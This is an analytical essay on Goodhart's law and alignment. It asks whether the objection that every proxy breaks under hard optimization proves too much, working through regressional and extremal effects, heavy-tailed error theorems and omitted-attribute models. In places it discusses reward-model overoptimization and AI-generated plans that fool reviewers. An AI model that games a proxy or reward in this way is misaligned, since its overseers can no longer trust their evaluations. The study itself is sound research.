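# Whether "every proxy breaks under strong optimization" proves too much

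## What the objection says and what it is to prove too much

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It comes from British monetary policy in the 1970s and has since been applied to schools, hospitals, research funding and AI alignment, which is the effort to get AI systems to do what the people who build and use them want. In alignment, it is usually raised as an objection to training a system on some measurable stand-in for good behaviour. The objection is that any such stand-in will fail once a capable system optimizes it hard enough. A common reply is that this proves too much, since people and companies pursue stand-ins every day without catastrophe. The two sides often misunderstand each other, largely because they mean different things by "every" and "breaks".

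Parents and governments want children to be educated, but nobody can measure education directly, so they measure test scores. Education in this example is the true goal, written V, which is what the designer or principal (the person on whose behalf others act) wants. The test score is the proxy, written U, which is a measurable stand-in that people optimize in place of the true goal. The philosopher Sven Neth lists other proxies in *Against Proxy Optimization*, such as step counts for health and citation counts for good research.

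The proxy works under light pressure. Pupils who know more score higher, so a school that puts extra teaching where its results are weak will raise both scores and learning. If the government then ties teachers' pay to the results, teachers start to drill past papers. If the school's survival depends on the results, someone eventually changes the answers. Scores rise at every step, but learning rises for a while, flattens, and may then fall as drilling replaces everything else. A proxy that nobody revises during this process is a fixed proxy, and most of the argument concerns fixed proxies.

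### From monetary targets to AI

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation by steering the money supply. Each bank tended to pick the monetary aggregate, or definition of the money supply, whose relationship to incomes, and hence to inflation, had looked most stable. By 1975 many of the relationships between aggregates and incomes had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked on this in a paper at a conference in Sydney that July. He said that any regularity an economist observes "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) credits the paper with the first reference to Goodhart's law.

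He did not intend it as a serious law. In the first-person account that appears online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. He explains there that people change their behaviour to meet targets that affect them, and that authorities like to show that they hit the targets they set. He also grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the old relationships anyway. Part of the pattern may be due to chance. A bank that compares several aggregates and picks the one with the steadiest record will tend to pick one that has been lucky, and that one would have become somewhat less steady even if nobody had put any pressure on it.

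Goodhart had said that regularities "tend to" collapse, but later writers dropped the hedge. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote of "every measure which becomes a target". In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the version most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

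Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extended the argument to AI in *Goodhart's Curse*, a page on the online reference site Arbital. He combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis. Someone who estimates the value of many options and picks the one with the highest estimate will probably pick one they have overestimated, even if their estimates are right on average, and the expected overestimate grows with the number of options. So a system that searches for very high values of U is in effect searching for places where U exceeds V, even if it has no bad intent and no second party is gaming the measure. A more powerful system searches a larger space and finds smaller loopholes, so Yudkowsky expects the problem to get worse as AI improves.

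He also admits on that page that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and he gives a case where it does little harm. Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, had pointed out to him that if two quantities are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution, picking the highest value of the one you can see is still the best way to get a high value of the one you want. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a system that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness and ends up making molecule-sized smiley faces, which contain no happiness. A world of truly happy people would also have more smiles than usual, though perhaps only 10⁻³⁰ of the possible number. The best world for V (happiness) therefore does fairly well on U (smiles), but the best world for U is worthless on V. He offers that asymmetry as a hint at the missing condition but doesn't develop it further.

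### The objection, premise by premise

People rarely write the objection out in full. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. This proposal has an AI system optimize a proxy U in place of the true goal V.
2. Every proxy breaks when something optimizes it hard enough.
3. A capable AI system will optimize U very hard.
4. So U will break.
5. When the proxy in an alignment proposal breaks, the result is a disaster.
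6. So this alignment proposal fails.

The problem starts with the phrase "hard enough" in premise 2, which can be read in two ways. The eventual claim is that for every proxy U there is some optimization strength s that breaks it (∀U ∃s: U breaks at s). The in-use claim is that every proxy U breaks at s(U), the strength with which a system actually optimizes it (∀U: U breaks at s(U)).

Optimization strength is how far a process moves outcomes from what would have happened without it, and it can be measured in bits of selection. Picking the better of two random options is one bit, and picking the best of about a million is 20 bits. Suppose one proxy breaks at 15 bits and another at 40. The claim that every proxy eventually breaks is true of both, but a system that applies 20 bits will break the first and get good results from the second. If a designer can always build a somewhat better proxy,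 then no single level of optimization breaks every proxy, even though each one breaks at some level.

Every bridge collapses under some load, so engineers find out what that load is. Yudkowsky's comparison is with rockets, where enormous pressures break parts that would survive in gentler kinds of engineering. That is a claim about how much pressure to expect, which is separate from the claim that everything breaks eventually.

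The formal arguments mostly support the claim that a proxy eventually breaks. Neth's case against maximizing a fixed proxy is explicitly about the long run. He notes that it is compatible with real short-run gains, and that nothing follows about how quickly things turn bad without further assumptions about the optimizer's path. So the third premise, that the system will optimize U very hard, has to mean something stronger, that it will optimize past the breaking point of this particular U. To know that, we would need at least a rough idea of both the breaking point and the optimization pressure. From Yudkowsky's point about larger search spaces, we can infer that the risk grows as systems improve, but we can't estimate either quantity.

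### What "breaks" can mean

When a school district puts heavy weight on test scores, any resulting failure is benign if pupils still learn more than they would have without the scores, but less than the scores suggest. It is weak if they learn no more than they would have anyway and only the scores rise. It is strong if they end up knowing less than they would have. A catastrophe is a strong failure that is very large and irreversible, and no testing regime has come near one.

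Each case is compared with no optimization at all. Optimizing a proxy can go past the point where it helps pupils most and still leave them better off than they would have been without it. Optimizing further is then a mistake, even though the policy as a whole has helped.

How badly a proxy fails depends on what the result is compared with, as a toy case of Neth's shows. Suppose there are two good things, x and y, say happiness and beauty. The true goal is x + y, neither can go below zero, and limited resources allow only combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best attainable total is about 6.6. Someone who maximizes the proxy x alone ends with y at zero and a total of about 4.25. That is about 2.4 below the best attainable total, wherever they began. Compared with the starting point, though, the same maximization can be a loss or a gain. A person who began with x and y both at 3 drops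 from 6 to 4.25, which is strong failure, while a person who began with both at 2 rises from 4 to 4.25, which is benign.

Much writing on the subject does not separate these grades of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. That can happen without anyone being worse off. Strathern's own example was the upper-second-class degree: the more everybody expects to get one, the less it tells you about who is better, though the students may be as well taught as before. Elsewhere Manheim and Garrabrant describe the point of overoptimization as the one where going further is "ineffective or harmful", which covers everything from weak failure to strong.

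The objection relies on "breaks" meaning something mild in its evidence and something severe in its conclusion. The evidence that every proxy breaks is strongest for benign breaking. Any measure with some error will overrate the top scorers, and Manheim and Garrabrant say this cannot be avoided. But the conclusion that an alignment proposal fails requires at least strong failure, or catastrophe if the concern is human extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of shift equivocation, where a term changes meaning within an argument. In its example, "the end of life" means death in one premise and life's purpose in the other, which leads to the conclusion that death is happiness.

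Even if U and V diverge, it also doesn't follow that V gets worse. *All I know is Goodhart*, a blog post on the mathematics of the problem, separates the claim that a proxy exists from the claim that maximizing it too much is harmful. Suppose an agent knows only that U differs from V by some error, and that each possible error is as likely as its mirror image. The errors then cancel in expectation, and the agent's best policy is to maximize U.

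*The reverse Goodhart problem* makes the same point from the opposite direction. If a goal V falls below its proxy U when U is extreme, then its mirror image, V′ = 2U − V, rises above U by the same amount, and U is equally a proxy for both. Optimizing U hard therefore gives less than expected to someone who wants V and more than expected to someone who wants V′. So if we expect disappointment, it must be because of something particular about human values, for instance that they are fragile and lose most of their worth when any one component is missing. That is quite plausible, but it is a premise that the reconstruction above doesn't contain.

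### Keeping the reasoning and changing the subject

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning, applied to a different subject, leads to a false conclusion. *Proving Too Much* (2013), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, makes this objection to Anselm's ontological argument, the medieval attempt to derive God's existence from the idea of the greatest conceivable being. The same steps would produce jelly donuts on demand. A simpler example in the post is the claim that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove God, which would also mean that you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot.

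The six steps apply just as well if we replace the AI system with a school district. The district optimizes test scores in place of education, every proxy breaks under enough optimization, and districts push hard to raise scores, so the result should be a disaster, but we don't see one. Critics of the objection tend to choose grander examples, such as corporations that pursue profit or people who love their families imperfectly, but they make the same argument.

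*On Proving Too Much* (Mizrahi 2013) distinguishes at least three things people can mean when they say an argument proves too much. The relevant one here assumes that the form of the argument is valid, so if a parallel argument of that form reaches a false conclusion, one of the parallel's premises must be false. But the parallel shares only some of its premises with the original. Both arguments claim that every proxy breaks when something optimizes it hard enough, but each makes its own claim about how strong the optimization is, one for school districts and the other for AI. A defender of the objection can therefore say that districts don't optimize hard enough, and keep everything they said about AI. This is a legitimate answer, but the objection then rests on a comparison of how strongly districts and AI optimize, which somebody has to argue for.

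A defender can also deny that the parallel conclusion is false. Someone who thinks the pursuit of profit has already done irreversible damage will not accept corporations as a counterexample.

A single proxy in real use that hasn't broken refutes the in-use claim, but not the eventual claim, because nobody has pushed that proxy to its limit. Refuting the eventual claim requires a proxy that holds up at every level of optimization. Garrabrant's pair of normally distributed quantities is one, provided that "breaks" means something worse than benign failure. So the everyday counterexamples refute the claim that would have established the conclusion. The eventual claim survives them, but it can't establish the conclusion without a further premise about how much optimization pressure there will be.

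A successful reply of this kind shows that the objection has a false or missing premise or uses a word in two senses, but it doesn't show which. It also doesn't make the proposal safe, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, as The Fallacy Files' *Fallacy Fallacy* points out. The proposal may still fail for the reason the objector had in mind, and filling in the missing step may show that it does.

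This matters in practice because in much alignment research, one person proposes a method and another looks for a case that defeats it. An objection that defeats every proposal gives the proposer nothing to fix and gives no one a reason to prefer a careful proposal to a careless one. A more helpful objection describes a particular output that scores high on U but is bad by V, and gives some idea of how hard a system would have to search to find it. The proposer also has to do more than reply that people manage it. That reply is a reason to look for whatever makes people manage it, but it doesn't yet show that the proposed method has that feature.

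Any particular case of a proxy breaking needs a mechanism, and Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects lists four. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Manheim and Garrabrant's article, illustrates them using height as a proxy for basketball ability.

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the measure. A random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6′3″.
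- Extremal: optimization moves the world into a range where the old relation no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: proxy and goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy. Hopeful players lie about their height.

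The four effects often occur together. Goodhart's story about central banks is largely adversarial, because it depends on people responding to a target. Yudkowsky's curse starts from the regressional effect, which needs no second party and occurs wherever a measure contains any error. This effect is the part of "every proxy breaks" that comes closest to being true without exception.

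## Selecting on a noisy measure: regressional Goodhart effects

Suppose a school gives a scholarship to whichever pupil scores highest on one test. The school wants to reward knowledge, V, but all it sees is the score, U. Some pupils guess well, some slept badly, and some get the one topic they revised. All of that goes into an error term X, so that

U = V + X.

In the simplest version of the model, a pupil's luck X is independent of their knowledge V and averages zero, so no pupil can expect a score that is too high or too low. But the top scorer's mark is still too high on average, because the pupil who comes top usually knows a lot and also had a good day. If V and X are both normal with the same spread, the best estimate of a pupil's V is the mean plus half the difference between their score and the mean, so half of the winner's lead over the mean is expected to be luck.

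### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse, which Yudkowsky combined with Goodhart's law, is the same effect in decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that the disappointment, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, can be large. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment.

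The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because those differences then determine the choice, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, fixed an error in their simulation. When the true values are one unit apart, the chooser picks the right option 73% of the time and can expect a disappointment of 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported.

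If all three options are worthless, the chooser loses nothing by picking the one that looks best. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, stresses that the optimizer's decisions are fine, but the naive estimate of how well they will turn out is wrong.

The curse can also lead to worse choices if some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that are typically off by $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with estimates that are typically off by $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about 90% of the time, so choosing it yields about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 for picking at random. The error in this example is not independent of the goal, because the bad options are also the hard ones to measure.

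Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which treats each estimate as evidence and pulls it towards what is typical for options of that sort, with noisier estimates pulled further. For the scholarship, this halves every pupil's lead over the average. That corrects the school's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged, because every score is equally noisy. It would change the ranking of Arbital's ten actions, though. On the same page, Yudkowsky worries that the remedy takes the prior and the noise estimates to be right, and that a wide enough search will find the places where they aren't.

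### How much hard selection buys

Let V and X be standard normal, so a random item has an expected V of zero. The second and third columns of the table compare choosing by V with choosing by U. The last column replaces the normal error with a rare glitch that adds 100 to the score of one item in 1,000, at random, while all other scores equal V exactly.

| Pick the best of | Expected V, choosing by V itself | Expected V, choosing by U with normal error | Expected V, choosing by U with the glitch |
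|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

With normal error, the candidate with the highest U always has about 71% of the V that a perfect measure would have found. The best of a million by U is about as good as the best of 2,000 by V, so roughly half the bits of selection go toward selecting for error. The best of the million scores about 6.9 on U, but its V is about 3.4. Still, as in Garrabrant's case, selecting harder on U always raises V on average.

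The glitch behaves quite differently. In a pool of 100, there is a 90% chance that no item has the glitch, and the measure then works perfectly. In a pool of 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one item has it, and a glitched item wins whatever its V. The best of 1,000 therefore has a slightly lower expected V than the best of 10. Expected V falls to about 0.9 at a pool of about 3,000, then recovers because larger pools contain many glitched items. A pool of a million has about 1,000, each with the same 100 points added, so the winner is the one with the highest V. Ten of the twenty bits of selection go to picking out the glitched items, and the other ten raise V as before. Expected V doesn't return to its level at 100 items until the pool exceeds 50,000.

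Someone who searches 3,000 items instead of 100 loses more than half of what they would have gained from selection, but still does better than picking at random. The failure is therefore benign on this report's scale at every point in the table.

### Why the tail of the error decides

The recovery depends on the glitch having a maximum size. If there were much rarer glitches worth 1,000 points, and still rarer ones worth 10,000, the search would keep finding bigger glitches, each affecting only a few items, and V would stay low however long it ran.

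Errors with this property are heavy-tailed, so extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose V is standard normal as before, but the probability that the error exceeds x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The expected V is about 1.3 for the top 10% of items by U, but only about 0.7 for the top 1%, 0.3 for the top 0.1%, and 0.1 for the top one in 27,000. As selection becomes even stricter, the gain eventually disappears.

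An ordinary check of the correlation between U and V across the whole pool would not have revealed this. The measure with the heavy-tailed error fails under hard selection, yet it has the highest correlation, about 0.76, compared with about 0.71 for the normal error and only about 0.30 for the glitch.

This happens because, at high values, increasing the heavy-tailed error takes much less selection than increasing a normal quantity. Moving a normal quantity from four standard deviations above average to five takes almost seven more bits, and each further step takes more than the last. Moving the error from 100 to 101 takes less than a twentieth of a bit, and further steps take even less. Selecting for very high U therefore mainly selects for large error.

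Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version, which Thomas and Kwa first worked out in blog posts. They model optimization as keeping only the items whose U is above a threshold t, and study how the expected V of those items changes as t grows. The result has two parts, both of which assume that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- If X is subexponential and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the expected V of the selected items falls back to the average of the whole pool. "Subexponential" is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when two independent errors add up to something huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge. "Sufficiently heavier" means that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.
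- If the tail of X is lighter than exponential, in the sense that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, and V has no upper limit, then the expected V of the selected items grows without limit.

The paper calls the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that the whole gain from optimization is lost, not that a disaster occurs.

For the first half, consider the items that score above a very high threshold t. Most of them have an ordinary V and an error X of nearly t. The error's tail is so flat there that an item with V a little above average is hardly more likely to pass than one with V a little below, so V has nearly the same distribution among these items as in the whole pool. An item could also pass with a moderately large V and a moderately large X, but for subexponential errors that is much rarer than one enormous X. Passing on V alone is rarer still, because of the condition on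 the tails, and items with a very low V are too scarce to matter. The average V of the items above t is therefore close to the average of the whole pool.

The proof of the second half is shorter. For any level c, items with V below c need an error at least one unit larger to reach the threshold than items with V above c + 1. When the error's tail is lighter than exponential, the larger error becomes vanishingly unlikely relative to the smaller one as t rises, so almost everything that clears the threshold has a V of at least c. Since this holds for any c, expected V grows without bound.

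If the true value V has a heavier tail than the noise, selecting strongly on the measure selects almost entirely for V. This could matter in fields where a few true values are enormous. Returns on financial assets are heavy-tailed, for example, so the top result in a noisy ranking of investments may mostly reflect true value.

Both halves describe the limit, but not how much selection it takes to get close to it. The glitch shows that it can take a lot. Although the glitch satisfies the conditions for unlimited V, a search of 1,000 items does worse than a search of 10.

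### Why independent error can't make things worse than chance

With independent error, selection on U never gives a lower expected V than a random pick. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post with the earlier version of the theorem, proves this in a few lines. If the error is fixed at some value x, an item clears the threshold t exactly when its V is at least t − x. The average V of items above a cut-off can't be lower than the average V of all items. This holds for every x, so it also holds for any mixture of error values. Picking the item with the highest U out of n works the same way, because with the errors fixed, a higher V never lowers an item's chance of being picked.

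El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) seem to contradict this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They study the same model, also with independent error, and conclude that maximizing the measure harms the goal when the error has a thick enough tail.

The two results are compatible because they use different measures of harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take the top fraction α of items by U and calculate the correlation between U and V within that group. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation is close to zero and strong if it is negative. A negative correlation means that, among the selected items, those with higher U tend to have lower V.

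The error from the earlier example, which exceeds x with probability 1/x³, shows how that happens. If such an error must be at least x to get an item over the threshold, it will average 1.5x. With a threshold of 11, an item with V = 1 needs an error of at least 10, so its score will average 16 if it qualifies. An item with V = 0 needs an error of at least 11, so its score will average 16.5 if it qualifies. The worse item has the higher average score, so raising the threshold further will favour it.

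Harm in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sense is therefore a fall from a peak. In their plot for this kind of error, the expected goal rises as selection gets stricter, drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no optimization. It is right to stop at the peak, since stricter selection lowers the expected goal. This report's baseline is no optimization, however, so in its terms their strong Goodhart's law is a weak failure in the limit and a benign one before it.

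Their other cases are consistent with this. When the goal is bounded and the error is exponential, which is the borderline between light and heavy tails, the expected goal rises to a plateau, and the correlation among the selected items is exactly zero. When both are normal, the correlation among the top scorers goes to zero extremely slowly, which they call a very weak Goodhart's law. That label can mislead, because the correlation shrinks as the selected items' scores become more similar, while their expected V, as the table shows, keeps rising.

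For a log-normal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang have only numerical results, which suggest that the goal rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that the expected goal must eventually fall back to its average, because a log-normal error is subexponential and the goal in this case is bounded.

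El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that if a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, it may be counterproductive to select more narrowly than the top 49%, and that safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is much too strict as a general rule, because it comes from cases with thick-tailed error and a bounded goal. With normal error, a correlation of 0.71 is enough to make the best of a million worth having. Even with thick-tailed error, they find that if the goal has a power-law tail too, the point where narrower selection becomes counterproductive can be about one item in four million, when the rule would have put it at one in 256.

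### What this mechanism can support

If the error is independent, then, the regressional effect supports a universal claim in the objector's argument only about benign failure. Benign failure happens at every strength of optimization, so the claim covers proxies in actual use as well as proxies at the limit. Weak failure requires a further premise about the tails, and even then it happens only in a limit that real selection may not come near. Strong failure can't happen, so here a proxy's errors are no reason to think that optimizing it will make things worse.

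Weak failure can still be serious if someone is relying on the selection. Suppose a laboratory uses an AI system to generate many research plans and carries out the one human reviewers rate highest. If the reviewers' errors are heavy-tailed and the search is very long, the chosen plan is no better than a random one. With an average pool of plans, this only wastes effort. But if most of the plans are dangerous, the laboratory will probably carry out a dangerous one, which it was relying on the reviewers to prevent.

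The weakest part of the model is its assumption that error is independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues themselves say seems to be violated in practice. An ambitious plan has more at stake than a modest one and is also harder to judge, so the size of the error will tend to grow with how good or bad the plan could be. If a plan persuades its reviewers by manipulating them, the manipulation both raises its score and makes it bad, so the error depends on the plan's quality, unlike luck in an exam.

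If the errors depend on V, light tails no longer guarantee that harder selection keeps raising V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of V, but only items with V between −1 and 1 have any error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from this middle group. The paper says expected V tends to zero as selection gets stronger. The limit should be 1, because selection still favours the upper edge of the group, but V does stop rising there. They also suspect that dependence explains why optimizing a language model hard against a reward model (a model trained on human judgements that scores outputs) makes the outputs worse even though the scores look light-tailed.

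Dependence between the error and the goal can also produce strong failure, as it does on a small scale in Arbital's example of ten actions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the error has its thickest tail where the goal is worst, optimizing U can drive the expected goal down without limit. They also simulate a simple recommender system whose user comes to want more of whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm underestimates this drift. The test score and the user's real satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8 across the versions, but the version with the best test score gets 986 for satisfaction, while the most satisfying version gets 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple example compelling evidence about real systems, but its error comes from a feedback loop that the test doesn't model, so averaging out luck wouldn't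 remove it.

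## Leaving the range where the measure worked: extremal Goodhart effects

If the school gave every pupil a hundred short tests instead of one and averaged the marks, most of the luck would cancel, and the scholarship would very likely go to one of the pupils who knew most. More precise measurement fixes that kind of failure. It wouldn't help in MIRI's basketball example, because nobody disputes that Robert Wadlow was 8′11″. People learned how height relates to basketball by watching players of ordinary height, and the relation doesn't hold at 8′11″.

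This is the extremal Goodhart effect. If a more precise measurement of the same quantity would have helped, the problem was noise, which is the regressional effect. If the proxy was measured exactly and the result was still bad, the problem was probably the relation between the proxy and the goal.

The test needs care when the proxy captures only part of the goal. A random seven-footer plays basketball worse than the best player, and measuring his height to the millimetre won't change that. MIRI still counts this as regressional, because the rule people learned from ordinary players, that taller means better on average, still holds at seven feet.

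*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Someone who has watched a thousand basketball players between 5′8″ and 7′ can work out how far to trust height as a sign of ability in that range, and use the Bayesian remedy to correct their estimates. Those observations don't show how well someone who is 8′11″ would play.

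### Smiles and other exact measures

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, suggested in 2001 that people could hard-wire superintelligent machines to value the happiness they recognize in human faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accuses Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than truth. Hibbard has also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recognizer that tiny pictures wouldn't fool.

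Hibbard's answer amounts to a more precise measurement, which rules out the tiny pictures but not a person whose face a drug holds in a permanent smile. A perfect detector of smiling faces would correctly count that face. Adding voices and body language makes happiness harder to fake, but the machine is still measuring expressions of happiness.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate two ways in which a relation can fail outside its usual range. In what they call model insufficiency, one relation holds everywhere, but people have fitted too simple a version of it. For example, a gentle curve looks like a straight line over a short stretch, but selecting for extreme values leads to a part of the curve that the line no longer fits. In a change in regime, the relation itself is different past some point. Their example is wind speed and height, whose relation changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.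 Enough careful observation in the ordinary range could in principle reveal a curve, but not a change in regime.

A variation on Garrabrant's well-behaved pair of normal quantities illustrates how much selection it can take to reach such an edge. Let U and V be standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and suppose physical limits rule out any item for which U² + V² exceeds 25. Expected V rises with U until it reaches about 2.7 at a U of about 3.7, which roughly one item in 10,000 exceeds. Beyond that, the limit lowers expected V. V can be at most 2.2 when U is 4.5 and at most 1.0 when U is 4.9. At the highest possible U, which is 5, V must be zero, the average of the whole pool. The example involves no measurement error, and a sample of a few hundred items would probably show no sign of the limit.

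Some people would reserve the name "Goodhart" for failures like these. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first set out the four effects, argues that the regressional effect isn't Goodhart's law at all, because an imperfect measure obviously gives imperfect results and the measure gets no worse at the upper end. The reply prefers to count only failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation brings. Manheim and Garrabrant concede part of this in a footnote to their paper, where they say that nobody had stated the original sayings formally, so their categories don't match what Goodhart was discussing.

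The post is right about well-behaved errors but wrong about heavy-tailed ones, where stricter selection lowers expected V, so the measure does get worse at the upper end. Renaming the regressional effect doesn't help the objection either. If it is not a Goodhart effect, "every proxy breaks" loses the only instance that holds almost without exception. If it is one, that instance is also the mild one. In both cases, a prediction of anything worse than disappointment has to be based on one of the other effects.

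### Errors that depend on the goal

If a proxy U equals the goal V plus an error X, then in an extremal failure X depends on V. When smiles are the proxy for happiness, the error is modest for ordinary faces. It is enormous for molecular smiley-faces, where there is no happiness at all. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that presents the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, finds the theorem's assumption that V and X are independent implausible, because people usually worry about proxies that track the goal in one domain and diverge from it in another.

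Kwa and colleagues give an example that shows how much it matters whether error depends on V. V is standard normal, and only items with V between −1 and 1 have any error, which is normal with a variance of 4. The table compares this with a pool where every item's error has that same distribution.

| Keep the top | Expected V, error only for middling items | Expected V, same error for every item |
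|---|---|---|
| 37% | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 14% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| 2% | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| 0.5% | 0.36 | 1.28 |
| 1 in 2.3 million | 0.57 | 2.28 |

The measure in the middle column is more accurate, since it scores the best and worst items perfectly, but it does much worse under hard selection. The excellent items no longer get the upward errors that would have kept them ahead of overrated mediocre ones. So when selection still works under independent light-tailed error, it's partly because the measure overrates good items as often as bad ones.

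The middle column recovers slowly towards its limit of 1. To score above 10, an item with V = 1 needs an error of more than 9 and an item with V = 0 needs an error of more than 10, which makes the first about 12 times as likely to qualify. At a threshold of 50 the ratio is about 240,000. The selected items therefore concentrate just below V = 1, and expected V is about 0.91 at that threshold. This failure is benign on the usual comparison with no optimization, but the result falls far short of the unlimited gains that independence would have implied.

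Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In one, V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. The expected V of items scoring above a high threshold m then approaches m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which grows with m. They prove this for a greater than b, but the formula holds as long as a + c, the covariance between the proxy U and the goal V, is positive. So if everything is jointly normal, any proxy that is positively correlated with the goal keeps working however hard anyone selects on it.

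They conclude too broadly that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when goal and error both have light tails. The error in the table above also has light tails, yet V stalls at 1. The joint normal case avoids this because the relation in ordinary items holds unchanged at the extremes, whereas in an extremal failure it does not.

Their other case produces strong failure. V has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error tends to be larger when V is smaller. In the simplest version, the error is 1 plus an exponential quantity that averages 1/V, so the average error is 1.5 for an item with V = 2 and 101 for an item with V = 0.01. Selecting for high U then mostly picks items with very low V, and the expected V of the top 1% is about 0.01. In the independent-error model of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the expected V of the selected items could not have fallen below the pool average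 of 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of the pattern with independent error. This is true if optimization is measured by the height of the threshold, but a threshold of 100 selects far fewer items when large errors are rare. When the same fraction of items is selected, the difference disappears in the limit. The top one in 10,000 items then have an average V of about 0.0001 whichever tail the error has, and halving the fraction selected halves that average.

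### Many valued things and one budget

These errors are contrived, so they don't explain why a real proxy would have its worst errors where the goal is least satisfied. Competition for resources is one reason.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes, and the principal wants more of each. Every attribute has a minimum value, and a cost function that rises with each attribute limits which states are possible. The principal gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. The robot may move through the possible states in any way, provided it eventually gets the proxy as high as it can go.

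Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true goal is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use the sum of revenue and engagement quality as their proxy. In their plot, the true goal rises at first as the system optimizes the proxy, then levels off and falls quickly. The same happens for each of the six pairs of attributes they could have chosen. The best possible total is 20, with every attribute at 5. Maximizing the proxy brings revenue and engagement quality to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

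The zeros follow from a short theorem. If the process settles at some state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little without reducing the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy covers. The proxy would go up, so the original state wasn't the maximum. The result doesn't require measurement error or a robot hostile to the omitted attributes.

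Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", because an attribute might be worth so little that a sensible planner would give it nothing. The outcome alone therefore doesn't show harm.

Neth's two-feature example shows how V can rise and then fall as an optimizer pushes up a proxy. V = x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Suppose x and y both start at 3, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ is 16. The optimizer can raise x to about 3.58 without lowering y, which increases V from 6 to about 6.6. Beyond that point, raising x requires lowering y, at first by 1.5 units for each unit of x. When x reaches 4, the rate is 4 to 1, y has dropped to 2, and V is back at 6. Raising x by about another quarter of a unit brings y to zero and V to about 4.25.

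About four fifths of the rise in x happens before V drops below its starting level, so anyone judging the proxy by results up to then would have called it a success. If x and y both start at 2, there is more slack, and V rises from 4 to 6 before falling back to 4.25. The optimizer could also trade y away before the free resources run out, in which case V might fall from the first step.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

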